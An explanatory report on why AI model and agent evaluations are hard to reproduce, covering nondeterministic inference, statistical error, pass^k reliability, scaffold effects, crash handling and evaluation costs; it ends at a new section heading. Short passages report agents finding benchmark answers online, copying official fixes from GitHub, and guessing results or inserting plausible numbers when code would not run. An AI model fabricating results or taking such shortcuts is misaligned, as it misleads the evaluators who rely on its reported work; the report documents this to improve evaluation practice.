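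Experiments by Thinking Machines Lab are strong evidence that batch size caused the differences between runs, at least in its setup. When the company rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The company rejects the common explanation that language model results vary because a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. The models' usual operations don't depend on that order, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

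The fix slows the server. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the fixed order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown when users share a server. When one of eleven requests running together needed a repeatable answer, output fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415, because the slower operations applied to the whole batch. Commercial providers have little reason to accept this slowdown for all users.

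Factors other than batch size can also change the order. Providers split large models across several GPUs, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that the number of GPUs can change the output even with greedy decoding. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines prefix caching, in which a server reuses its earlier work on the opening of a prompt. The experimenters sent every request alone, so the batch could not vary, but reusing the cache could still change the reply.

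The effect of this variation depends on the reply. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that it is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. A one-letter answer from a confident model is therefore unlikely to change, while a long chain of reasoning can branch at many points. The paper also concludes that this kind of noise is unlikely to explain differences in benchmark scores between models. Changing the serving software can have a larger effect, and *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which that change alone moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

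### When the model changes behind its name

An evaluator who uses a hosted model can't check exactly what is running under that name. The provider can update the weights, store them with fewer digits to save memory (quantization) or change the serving software without renaming the model. A dated name helps to identify the weights but not the system that runs them. In the collection that Batzner and colleagues assembled, 98% of the published results don't identify the platform that served the model.

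Repeats from a single afternoon are unlikely to reveal a change in the model, because they probably all use the same version. To detect one, the evaluator has to save a set of prompts and rerun it at intervals. The comparison also needs a baseline, since two runs of an unchanged model will differ by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which compares answers to the same questions, includes a trial with two samples from one unchanged model, and fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change.

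Most evaluations have no check for changes in a provider's service. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models through their providers' services over two weeks, and acknowledge that their data could not show whether a service changed during that time. Comparing a new model's score with an old published one is therefore weaker evidence than running both models in the same week. Anyone who needs a fixed reference can download an open-weight model and keep its files and the software used to run it.

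### The standard error and the paired comparison

Some variation will remain however careful the evaluator is, so it helps to know how large a difference chance could produce. Suppose a model gets a share p of n items right, and each item scores 1 or 0. A share p of the scores lie 1 − p away from the average, and the rest lie p away from it. The variance of a single score, which is the average squared distance, is therefore

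p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Suppose model A answers 350 of 500 items correctly (70%) and model B answers 365 correctly (73%). Their standard errors are 2.05 and 1.99 points. For independent samples the variances add, so the standard error of the gap is √(2.05² + 1.99²), or about 2.85 points. The 3-point gap is therefore about one standard error, which could easily occur by chance. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they take it seriously.

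This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same items. Suppose the results look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 330 | 20 |
| A wrong | 35 | 115 |

Exactly one model is right on only 55 of the 500 items. An item scores +1 if only B gets it right, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 15/500, the same 3 points as before. The average squared score is 55/500 = 0.11, so the variance is 0.11 − 0.03² = 0.1091. The standard error is √(0.1091/500), or about 1.48 points, so the same gap is now about two standard errors.

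The evidence for B is much stronger but still borderline. If the models were equally good, the 55 items would split at least as unevenly as 35 to 20 about 6% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired method wherever possible because it needs no extra model calls. The method does need both models' results on every item, which a table of averages doesn't contain.

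Both calculations assume that the items are independent. The 2,500 items in MGSM are 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German too. When Miller treats the translations of a problem as one group, the standard error rises from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, it triples. The usual formula also leaves out the effects of the prompt and the scoring method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing that found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

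### When more repeats stop helping

Running each item several times and averaging the results removes some of the noise. How much depends on where the noise comes from. Let xᵢ be the model's chance of getting item i right. These chances differ from item to item, so another set of items would have given another average. On top of that, each attempt at item i is a random draw with variance xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). Averaging K repeats divides only this second part by K:

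Var(score) = [ Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)] / K ] / n,

where Var(x) is the variance between items and E[x(1 − x)] is the average variance between repeats.

Miller works through a case in which the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The item variance is then 1/12 and the repeat variance 1/6. For a benchmark of 500 items, this gives the following standard errors, in percentage points:

| Repeats per item | For new items of the same kind | For these 500 items only |
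|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 1.29 | 0 |

The two columns correspond to different questions, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) also distinguishes. Enough repeats will show how well a model does on exactly these items, but not how well it does on such tasks in general, because the items are only a sample. More repeats help little with the general question once the repeat variance divided by K is small compared with the item variance. In this example, four repeats of 500 items take 2,000 attempts and bring the standard error down to 1.58 points. A thousand items with one attempt each give the same standard error with half the attempts, but someone has to write the extra 500 items.

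Zhou and colleagues measured how much results varied between runs and between problems, using 99 recent programming problems with five runs of each. On average, a model passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five runs, so repeats had little variation to average out. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the uncertainty by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The common mistake of treating all 495 runs of a model as independent had a much larger effect, making the margin of error about half as wide as it should be for claims about new problems. With correct margins, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three repeats, mainly to measure the two kinds of variation, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

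Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that averaging over repeats can help a great deal. The two results are compatible because Wang compares pairs of models, while Zhou and colleagues' limit applies to a single model's score. Similar models tend to find the same items hard, so much of the item variance cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The repeat variances of the two models don't cancel. They add up:

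Var(gap) = [ Var(x_A − x_B) + (E[x_A(1 − x_A)] + E[x_B(1 − x_B)]) / K ] / n.

On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 items, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant if the evaluator treats their results as independent samples. Comparing the models item by item reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over enough repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. On CRUXEval, another coding benchmark, differences between items contributed more noise than differences between repeated runs at temperature 0.2, but less at 0.8. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, so repeated runs might have helped them more at a higher temperature.

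Evaluators can also use the formula to check in advance whether a benchmark is large enough. If they want an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level, and the chances are spread evenly for both models with a correlation of 0.5, they need about 3,600 items with one attempt per item, 1,450 with four attempts, and 730 with unlimited attempts. (Miller gives 969 for the last case because of an arithmetic slip that makes the variance of the difference 1/9 instead of 1/12.) By this standard, 500 items are too few to detect a 3-point gap reliably.

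Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeats. If the chances of success on true/false items are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, greedy decoding makes the model always succeed on items where its chance was above one half and always fail on those where it was below. The repeat variance disappears, but the item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, equal to their previous total. The rerun will match the first run more closely, but the score is no better as an estimate of ability, and further repeats can no longer improve it. Miller advises changing the temperature only to study the model at the new setting.

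### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeats also reveal a difference that the average hides. Imagine two agents that each succeed in half of their attempts. The first always solves the same half of the tasks, while the second has an even chance on every task. Evaluators use two measures to tell them apart: pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success chance x and independent attempts,

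pass@k = 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ and pass^k = xᵏ,

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With eight attempts, the first agent scores 50% on both measures. The second scores 99.6% on pass@8 and 0.4% on pass^8.

Since x is unknown, evaluators estimate both measures from n attempts with c successes. For pass^k they compute the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, a method that *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training agents, spells out:

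pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of groups that contain only failures. With eight successes in ten attempts, pass^4 comes to 70/210, or 33%. Raising the observed 80% to the fourth power would give 41%, which is too high on average.

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, for example by running tests on code. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended needs a high pass^k.

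The customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced the measure pass^k in 2024. The best agent at the time solved about 60% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but only about 25% in all eight attempts (pass^8). If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. The agent therefore solved some tasks reliably and others only sometimes or not at all.

Newer models still score much lower when they must succeed on every attempt. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or granting an employee access to software. Claude Opus 5 had the best average, with 66.5% on a single attempt and 47.5% on pass^20. Kimi-K3 was 9 points behind on a single attempt (57.4%) but 30 points behind on pass^20 (17.6%). Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but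 only 10.9% every time. The agent may not be responsible for every failure, because each attempt includes a conversation with a simulated user whose replies can also vary. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports a similar pattern for coding agents, whose scores are two to three times lower on pass^3 than on pass@3.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether agents are becoming more consistent as they improve. They ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant. The other was a set of 26 τ-bench airline tasks, left after the removal of 24 with errors. They measured the consistency of outcomes as the average of

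(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. The value is 1 if all five runs end the same way and 0.04 if they split three to two.

Consistency was low for all the models. An overall reliability score, which also covers rephrased instructions and the accuracy of stated confidence, improved only slightly over the period. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models can attempt a task in more ways. But an agent that fails every time also gets a perfect consistency score, so a weak model's consistency may partly reflect repeated failure.

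The team set the temperature to zero to exclude sampling, but users can't change this setting on reasoning models, so those ran with their defaults. Their inconsistency may therefore come from ordinary sampling as well as variation in the serving system.

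## Why agent evaluations are harder to repeat

An agent's score depends on everything the agent interacts with during a task. The agent may call the model dozens of times on a single task, and each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a small early difference can change the rest of the attempt. Rerunning the evaluation on the same setup doesn't show how the score would change if another team rebuilt that setup with slight differences.

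### What can change around the model

Many of the differences come from the scaffold. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in several scaffolds (which they call harnesses) on three sets of computer tasks, then read rollouts to see how attempts went wrong. The PI scaffold puts no time limit on a command unless the model sets one, and 34 runs got stuck on a command that never returned. OpenHands stops an attempt when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 was sending an edit command without the text to insert. Scaffolds also differ in what they do when a reply reaches the maximum length. PI ends the run, while openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs, 48 of which later earned some credit.

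Other differences come from outside the evaluator's computer. Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and any of those sites can change a page or block automated visitors between two runs. Containers don't keep the model fixed either, because it usually runs elsewhere, behind an API that keeps changing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes several such changes. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped a setting that many scaffolds relied on, so developers had to edit those scaffolds before testing the new models. On the day a new version of DeepSeek R1 came out, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the old name.

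Providers also limit how many requests a customer can send. If a scaffold neither retries a refused request nor reports the error, the harness records a wrong answer even though the model had no chance to respond. The same setting can also mean different things across providers. The software library that Kapoor and colleagues used translates "high" reasoning effort into 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI does not disclose what "high" means for its own.

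### Two crashed runs out of ten

Some attempts end without a result, and evaluators have to decide what to do with them. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A solves six, fails two and crashes on two. Agent B solves seven and fails three.

| Treatment of the two crashes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 6/10 = 60% | 70% |
| Drop them | 6/8 = 75% | 70% |
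| Rerun them, and both fail | 6/10 = 60% | 70% |
| Rerun them, and both succeed | 8/10 = 80% | 70% |

Agent B beats agent A if crashes count as failures and loses if the evaluators drop the crashed runs. An agent that solves s of n tasks and crashes on k scores s/n under the first rule and s/(n − k) under the second. The second rule assumes that the agent would have solved the crashed tasks at the same rate as the others. Agent A's rate on the others is 75%, so the rule in effect credits it with 1.5 of its two crashed tasks. That is often too generous, because long and difficult tasks give an agent more chances to crash. Dropping crashed runs also means that the two agents are no longer scored on the same tasks.

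How evaluators should score a crashed run depends on what caused the crash. If an agent fills up the computer's memory, a user would have the same trouble, so the run should count as a failure. If the provider's server went down, the crash is not evidence about the agent, and the evaluators should run the task again. They also need a rule for reruns, because rerunning only failures gives the agent extra chances. Li and colleagues report that they reran tasks affected by infrastructure problems, used only the last run of each task, and gave zero if that run still had no valid result. Evaluators who can't afford reruns can at least report the number of crashes, which lets readers work out the range from 60% to 80%.

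### An audit of fifty repositories

Evaluation software rarely makes it easy to find how many runs failed, crashed or were skipped. In an audit from May 2026, Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 popular repositories, including benchmarks, general harnesses, scaffolds and 15 frameworks for training models. None of the 50 repositories shows that number beside the headline score.

Nine of them log such failures somewhere else. Another 31 drop failures without a visible count, and in the other 11, failures can change the headline score with no sign that anything went wrong. (The counts add up to 51 because one package handles failures differently in two of its tests.) The treatment varies by repository. VisualWebArena, a benchmark for web agents, drops a task if the code can't read the verdict of the model that judges the answer. The benchmark code of aider, a coding assistant, keeps a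 crashed task and counts it as a failure. SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing software bugs, can delete an attempt that crashed or exceeded its cost limit, so the scorer never receives it.

The audit is good evidence that the problem is widespread in the code. It does not show how many published scores are wrong, because Masters and colleagues did not measure how often these failures occur in practice. A team can also count crashes itself and report them in its paper, even if its software doesn't.

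Masters and colleagues also list 37 discrepancies in reporting rules, where two sources give different figures for what appears to be the same measurement. Of these, 22 concern success rates, nine costs or token counts, and six timing. The figures differ by up to 24.6 percentage points for success rates and a factor of two for token counts.

This list is weaker evidence than the audit. By Masters and colleagues' own classification, only five of the 37 cases compare two treatments of the same output, request or attempt. The 24.6-point gap comes from changing the prompt template on a multiple-choice test, which changes what the model reads, not just how the result is reported. One of the timing cases compares two training programs that took 5,189 and 1,657 seconds on identical hardware, which is a real difference in speed. Many of the 37 cases are differences in configuration that a better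 reporting rule would not remove.

### Rescoring saved outputs

Masters and colleagues isolated the effect of the reporting rule much better in a separate experiment, where they took outputs that other teams had already published and changed only the method for converting them into a score.

| Benchmark | What they changed | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Scoring code | 0.6 |
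| GPQA (science questions) | Answer extraction | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Missing patches counted as failures or excluded | 2.3 |
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | Fixed rules or a language model as judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Final database or list of actions | 16.9 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | Definition of a pass | 20.9 |

In the SWE-bench case, two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless, both used GPT-4o. SWE-agent produced no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless produced none for four. If a missing patch counts as a failure, Agentless leads by 15.6 points. Excluding tasks without a patch raises SWE-agent's score more and cuts the lead to 13.3 points. The reporting rule therefore explains 2.3 points of the lead, and the rest comes from the patches. However, the list of 37 discrepancies includes the full 15.6 points.

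On τ-bench, one scorer compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state, while others compare the agent's actions with a reference list. An agent that looks up an unnecessary record can pass the first check and fail a strict version of the second. Whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher depends on the scorer, so anyone who claims that one is better at customer service needs to specify whether the agent's actions matter or only the final state of the database.

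In MLE-bench, agents build models for past contests on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The same submissions have a pass rate of 34.2% if a pass means beating the median entry and 13.3% if it means winning a gold medal. This is the largest shift in the experiment but the least surprising, since a gold medal is much harder to win. Evaluators can prevent confusion by stating which definition they used.

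Masters and colleagues conclude that the reporting rule matters more as evaluations become more complex. Their results are consistent with this, since scores changed by a point or less on the two simplest tests. But the size of each change depends on which rules the experimenters chose to compare, and requiring a gold medal is about as strict a rule as anyone could pick for MLE-bench. Six benchmarks are also too few to establish a trend.

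All of this work required saved outputs. Masters and colleagues propose that teams publish these outputs in a standard bundle called a rollout card, together with the rules used to produce each score.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton University, tries to remove differences between evaluations before the run by giving everyone the same harness. Developers write a Python function called `run`, which takes the tasks and returns the agent's answers. They decide what happens inside that function. The benchmark supplies the tasks, any files they need and the scoring code. The harness starts the agent, enforces the time limit, records the model calls and passes the answers to the scorer.

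Keeping the scaffold separate from the benchmark lets one agent attempt several benchmarks, and several agents attempt the same one, without anyone rewriting the scoring code. It also prevents clashes between the old software versions that a benchmark may need and the newer ones that an agent uses. Comparisons of several models using the same scaffold used to be rare. Kapoor and colleagues chose nine benchmarks and found that only two had results for four or more of their chosen models with the same scaffold.

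The harness can run an agent in three environments. Developers can run it on their own computers, without isolation, while they are still changing it. For repeatable tests of moderate size, each task runs in its own Docker container. For large evaluations, the harness rents hundreds of virtual machines from Microsoft Azure and runs the tasks in parallel, which cuts the time from weeks to hours. Kapoor and colleagues collected 21,730 rollouts this way for about $40,000.

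Even with a shared harness, websites can change and providers can replace models. HAL's scores are also imprecise despite its shared harness. Most evaluations ran only once because repeats were too expensive, so small gaps on the leaderboard may be due to chance.

### What the logs revealed

Kapoor and colleagues also examined 2,184 rollouts from four benchmarks using Docent, a tool in which a language model searches records for behaviour that the researchers describe. When they checked samples of the flagged rollouts by hand, 87% to 100% of the flags were correct. They did not measure how many cases the tool missed, so the true number of cases could be higher.

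In eight cases on AssistantBench, which tests how well agents find information online, the agent came across the benchmark's answer. One task was to find the closest place to eat near a state park in Connecticut that stays open until 11 p.m. on Wednesdays. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a dataset containing that exact question and the answer, McDonald's, and then searched for the restaurant to confirm it. In another case, GPT-4.1 saw the answer in a summary of a research paper and decided not to use it, so not all eight cases are cheating. On CORE-Bench, some agents that couldn't run a paper's code guessed the results or put plausible numbers into the program.

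τ-bench had a more serious problem. Its official repository includes an agent that reads a few worked examples before it starts, and some of those examples came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on evaluations with this agent when they noticed, and they discarded all of its results. They could not have detected the leak from the final scores, and anyone who reran the official code would have repeated it.

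Logs can also show passes that the agent did nothing to earn. For example, Zhu and colleagues' empty agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. HAL used the original version of τ-bench, so its airline scores may include some unearned passes.

Other failures came from the setup. Agents on AssistantBench are instructed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold had a separate way to signal failure. Some models used it and explained what was missing, and the scorer counted the explanation as a wrong answer. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. It might have failed anyway, but Kapoor and colleagues could not afford to replay the runs without the obstacles to find out.

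### How much the scaffold changes a score

Two studies from 2026 measure the effect of the scaffold by running the same models in several scaffolds. Li and colleagues tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. They also tested Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models, for a total of 66 configurations. The clearest reversal was on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

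| Scaffold | Tasks solved by Claude Opus 5 | Tasks solved by GPT-6 Astra | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | Claude, by 7.9 points |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | GPT, by 12.7 points |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | GPT, by 17.5 points |
| PI | 19 | 38 | GPT, by 30.2 points |

With so few tasks, chance could account for some of these differences. If the scores are treated as independent samples, each gap has a standard error of about 9 points. Claude's lead in OpenHands is smaller than that, so it's weak evidence that Claude is better there. GPT's lead in PI is far too large to dismiss as chance. The gap shifts by 38.1 points from OpenHands to PI, with a standard error of about 12, which is strong evidence that the scaffold affects the comparison.

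Models did not always score highest in their own developer's scaffold. Claude got its highest score in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, and GPT never got its highest score in Codex. Kimi K3 scored highest in openJiuwen on all three, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. openJiuwen is a toolkit, so the experimenters had to assemble the agent themselves, and on two benchmarks they also sent the model a message with the time remaining. Their work may account for some of Kimi's lead, though the lead was still 6.9 points on the third benchmark, where they did not add the message.

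*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) found smaller effects in a larger experiment. It ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks, once per combination, and gave partial credit for each completed part of a task. For nine of the models, the average score was between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in the best scaffold than in the worst. Much of that gap comes from Nanobot, the weakest scaffold overall. Without it, the gap for five of the models falls to between 2.6 and 4.1 points, and chance could explain part of what remains.

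The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Yao and colleagues trace some of this gap to tool names. Qwen kept trying to open files with a tool called `read` or `read_file`. OpenCode offers this tool in a form that Qwen can use, and Goose does not. Other models worked around this by opening files from the command line. But Qwen tried to use `read` or `read_file` on only 33 of the 261 tasks that Yao and colleagues inspected. Even if those calls made Qwen lose all credit on all 33 tasks, they would explain only about 13 points of the 39-point gap. In other Goose runs, Qwen worked out what to do but never wrote the plan or the files that the task required.

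The two studies agree more closely than their headline numbers do. On the two benchmarks where Li and colleagues gave partial credit, Claude's scores in the four general scaffolds varied by 7.2 and 9.7 points, about as much as in Yao and colleagues' data. On Terminal-Bench 4, which gives no partial credit, they varied by 27 points. An agent that does nearly everything right on a task there still scores zero on it, so a scaffold that helps it finish can make a large difference. Yao and colleagues' data show a smaller effect of the same kind. GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores in the six scaffolds other than Nanobot are within 3.3 points of each other, but the share of tasks it completes in full ranges from 23% to 32%.

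### When an outside test doesn't match the developer's

Developers usually publish scores from their own setup, and outside evaluators may not be able to reproduce that setup. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, tested o3 when it was released in April 2025 and got about 10%.

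Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, given the model more computing time, or tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had shown in December. OpenAI had said at the announcement that its figure came from aggressive computing settings, so both scores may well be accurate. But without OpenAI's rollouts, nobody outside the company could work out how much of the difference came from the model version, the problem set or the configuration.

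An outside evaluator's score isn't necessarily more reliable than the developer's. When HAL tested o3 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 46% of them with SWE-agent and none with HAL's own general-purpose scaffold. Since o3 could solve nearly half the tasks with SWE-agent, the zero probably reflects an incompatibility between the model and HAL's scaffold. OpenAI would have had good reason to object if HAL had published only the zero.

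### One common scaffold or the best one for each model

Evaluators disagree about whether to test every model in the same scaffold or each in the one that suits it best. With a common scaffold, two models use the same tools, prompts and limits, so a difference in their scores can't come from one team having built better software. A common scaffold also costs less, because nobody has to search for the best scaffold for each model.

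Testing two models with the same scaffold can still favour one of them. On the same 50 SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini at low reasoning effort both solved 54% with SWE-agent, but with HAL's general-purpose scaffold, Claude solved 42% and o4-mini 6%. An evaluator who used only one scaffold would have reported either a tie or a 36-point lead for Claude, depending on which one they chose.

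Testing each model in its best scaffold avoids this and is closer to what customers do, since they buy or build a whole system. It also gives a better idea of the most a model can achieve. But the result depends on how hard the tester searched for a good scaffold, and a developer will usually search harder for its own model. Choosing the highest of several scores also tends to overstate the result because of chance. If four scaffolds are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 5 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average.

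Evaluators can avoid that bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another. When Yao and colleagues did this, giving each model its own scaffold instead of a common one raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points. The average score, which includes partial credit, changed by at most 0.14 points in either direction. For most of their models, then, a well-chosen common scaffold gives nearly the same average score as an individual one, and searching for individual scaffolds is worthwhile mainly when partial credit doesn't count.

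A model that fits the common scaffold badly is still at a disadvantage, as Qwen would have been in Goose. Running the models in a second scaffold is a cheap way to check for this. If two models rank in the same order in both scaffolds, the claim that one is better has reasonable support. If the order reverses, the evaluators should report the two results separately and name the scaffold and its version each time.

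## What an evaluation costs and where the money goes

Evaluators pay for every attempt, so testing the same models in a second scaffold roughly doubles the bill. The cost of an agent evaluation is

cost = n · K · C · (F·p_F + H·p_H + O·p_O + G + E) + S,

where n is the number of tasks, K the number of runs per task and C the number of configurations. The brackets hold the average cost of one attempt. F, H and O are its numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, and p_F, p_H and p_O are the prices per token. G is the cost of grading the attempt, E is the cost of the computers the agent works on, and S is the cost of staff time.

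Cached input is the opening part of a prompt that the provider has recently processed and can reuse, usually at a large discount. Output costs the most per token, and it includes the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

### A worked bill

*TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million fresh input tokens, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The token counts below are invented but plausible for a short agent task.

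| | Tokens in one attempt | Cost | Cost with no cache discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 300,000 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Cached input | 1,200,000 | $0.60 | $6.00 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | 1,520,000 | $2.60 | $8.00 |

Running 100 tasks five times each on eight model-scaffold pairs takes 4,000 attempts and costs $10,400, excluding grading, computers and staff. With two runs per task, it costs $4,160. If the evaluators price cached tokens at the full rate in their accounts, they will record the five-run cost as $32,000, about three times what the provider charged.

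### Why most of the input is cached

An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the first request contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the fiftieth 100,000, for a total of 2.55 million. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple that total. Only 100,000 of the 2.55 million tokens are new, so 96% of the input can come from the cache.

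Real sessions look much the same. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites records of 8,058 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, in which 95.6% of input tokens came from the cache. Cached input made up about 59% of the bills, fresh input 30% and output 11%. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) finds that cached input accounts for about half the cost of two other coding agents, output for about a third and fresh input for 14%. The worked example has a smaller cached share. If 95.6% of its 1.5 million input tokens came from the cache, the cost of an attempt would fall to $1.55, and ignoring the cache discount would overstate that cost fivefold.

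Some published costs contain this error. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figures for SWE-agent count cached tokens at full price. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings from caching that ranged from 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 80% for GPT-5.2. If SWE-agent saved similar amounts, its reported costs are 1.7 to 5 times the actual costs.

A provider may also charge extra for putting text into the cache. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) uses a formula in which writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading from it costs a tenth. If all the fresh tokens in the worked example went into the cache, an attempt would cost $2.98 instead of $2.60. Weinberger and Hozez, who work at PointFive, compared their formula with 2,848 actual bills. Cache writes and reads accounted for about 80% of the total charged, and the formula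 could not account for 8.7%.

Prices can also rise with prompt length. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 per million fresh input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and at $4 and $18 for longer prompts.

Total token count is therefore a poor guide to cost. In one of Weinberger and Hozez's experiments, a compression tool removed 38.4% of the text that the agent's tools returned, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Yang and colleagues tested the common practice of hiding old tool outputs from the model. With one model, this practice lowered the cost by 19% when cached tokens had no discount and raised it by 116% when they cost a tenth of the normal price. Changing early text breaks the match with the cache, so the provider charges the full rate for everything after the change.

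Caching also makes costs harder to reproduce. If two configurations run side by side and their prompts begin with the same text, the later one can reuse processing already charged to the earlier one. Yang and colleagues found that in such a setup, giving an agent extra code to read seemed to raise its costs by 8%. After they removed the cache hits from other runs, the increase was 36%.

### Grading, computers and staff

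MLE-Bench, a set of 75 data-science contests, needs a graphics processor for 24 hours per contest, or 1,800 hours for one run of the benchmark. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices this at $2,700. Calls to OpenAI's o1-preview bring the total to about $5,500, so the processor time costs nearly as much as the model calls. Running six such models three times each would cost about $100,000.

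In PaperBench, an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face estimates that model calls for an agent using o1 cost $400 per paper, or $8,000 in all. A language model then grades the work against 8,316 criteria. Grading costs $66 per paper with o3-mini as the judge, bringing the total for the evaluation to about $9,500. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, twice as much as the attempt.

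Grading costs less than generating answers on most benchmarks, but it is still a noticeable part of the bill. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, has an estimated budget of $1,812 for collecting the runs and $1,131 for grading them. Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness*, spent $98.48 on grading answers to 525 clinical questions from HealthBench Professional. That is about 19 cents per question, compared with 29 cents for a direct answer from Anthropic's Fable 5.

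Published accounts of evaluation costs usually leave out staff time. Joshi and colleagues, for example, exclude setup and infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that, before their shared harness existed, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. A bug in the software they used to track costs took months to resolve.

Teams also pay for runs they don't report. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded their early runs because agents with web access had copied the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models. Building the tasks also costs money. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, reports spending $1,611 on model calls to build its 144 cases and $261 to run Claude Opus 5 on them. The $1,611 covers only the fifth of the candidate cases that its creators kept. If each rejected case cost as much as each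 kept one, construction came to about $8,000 in total.

### Measured costs from 2022 to 2026

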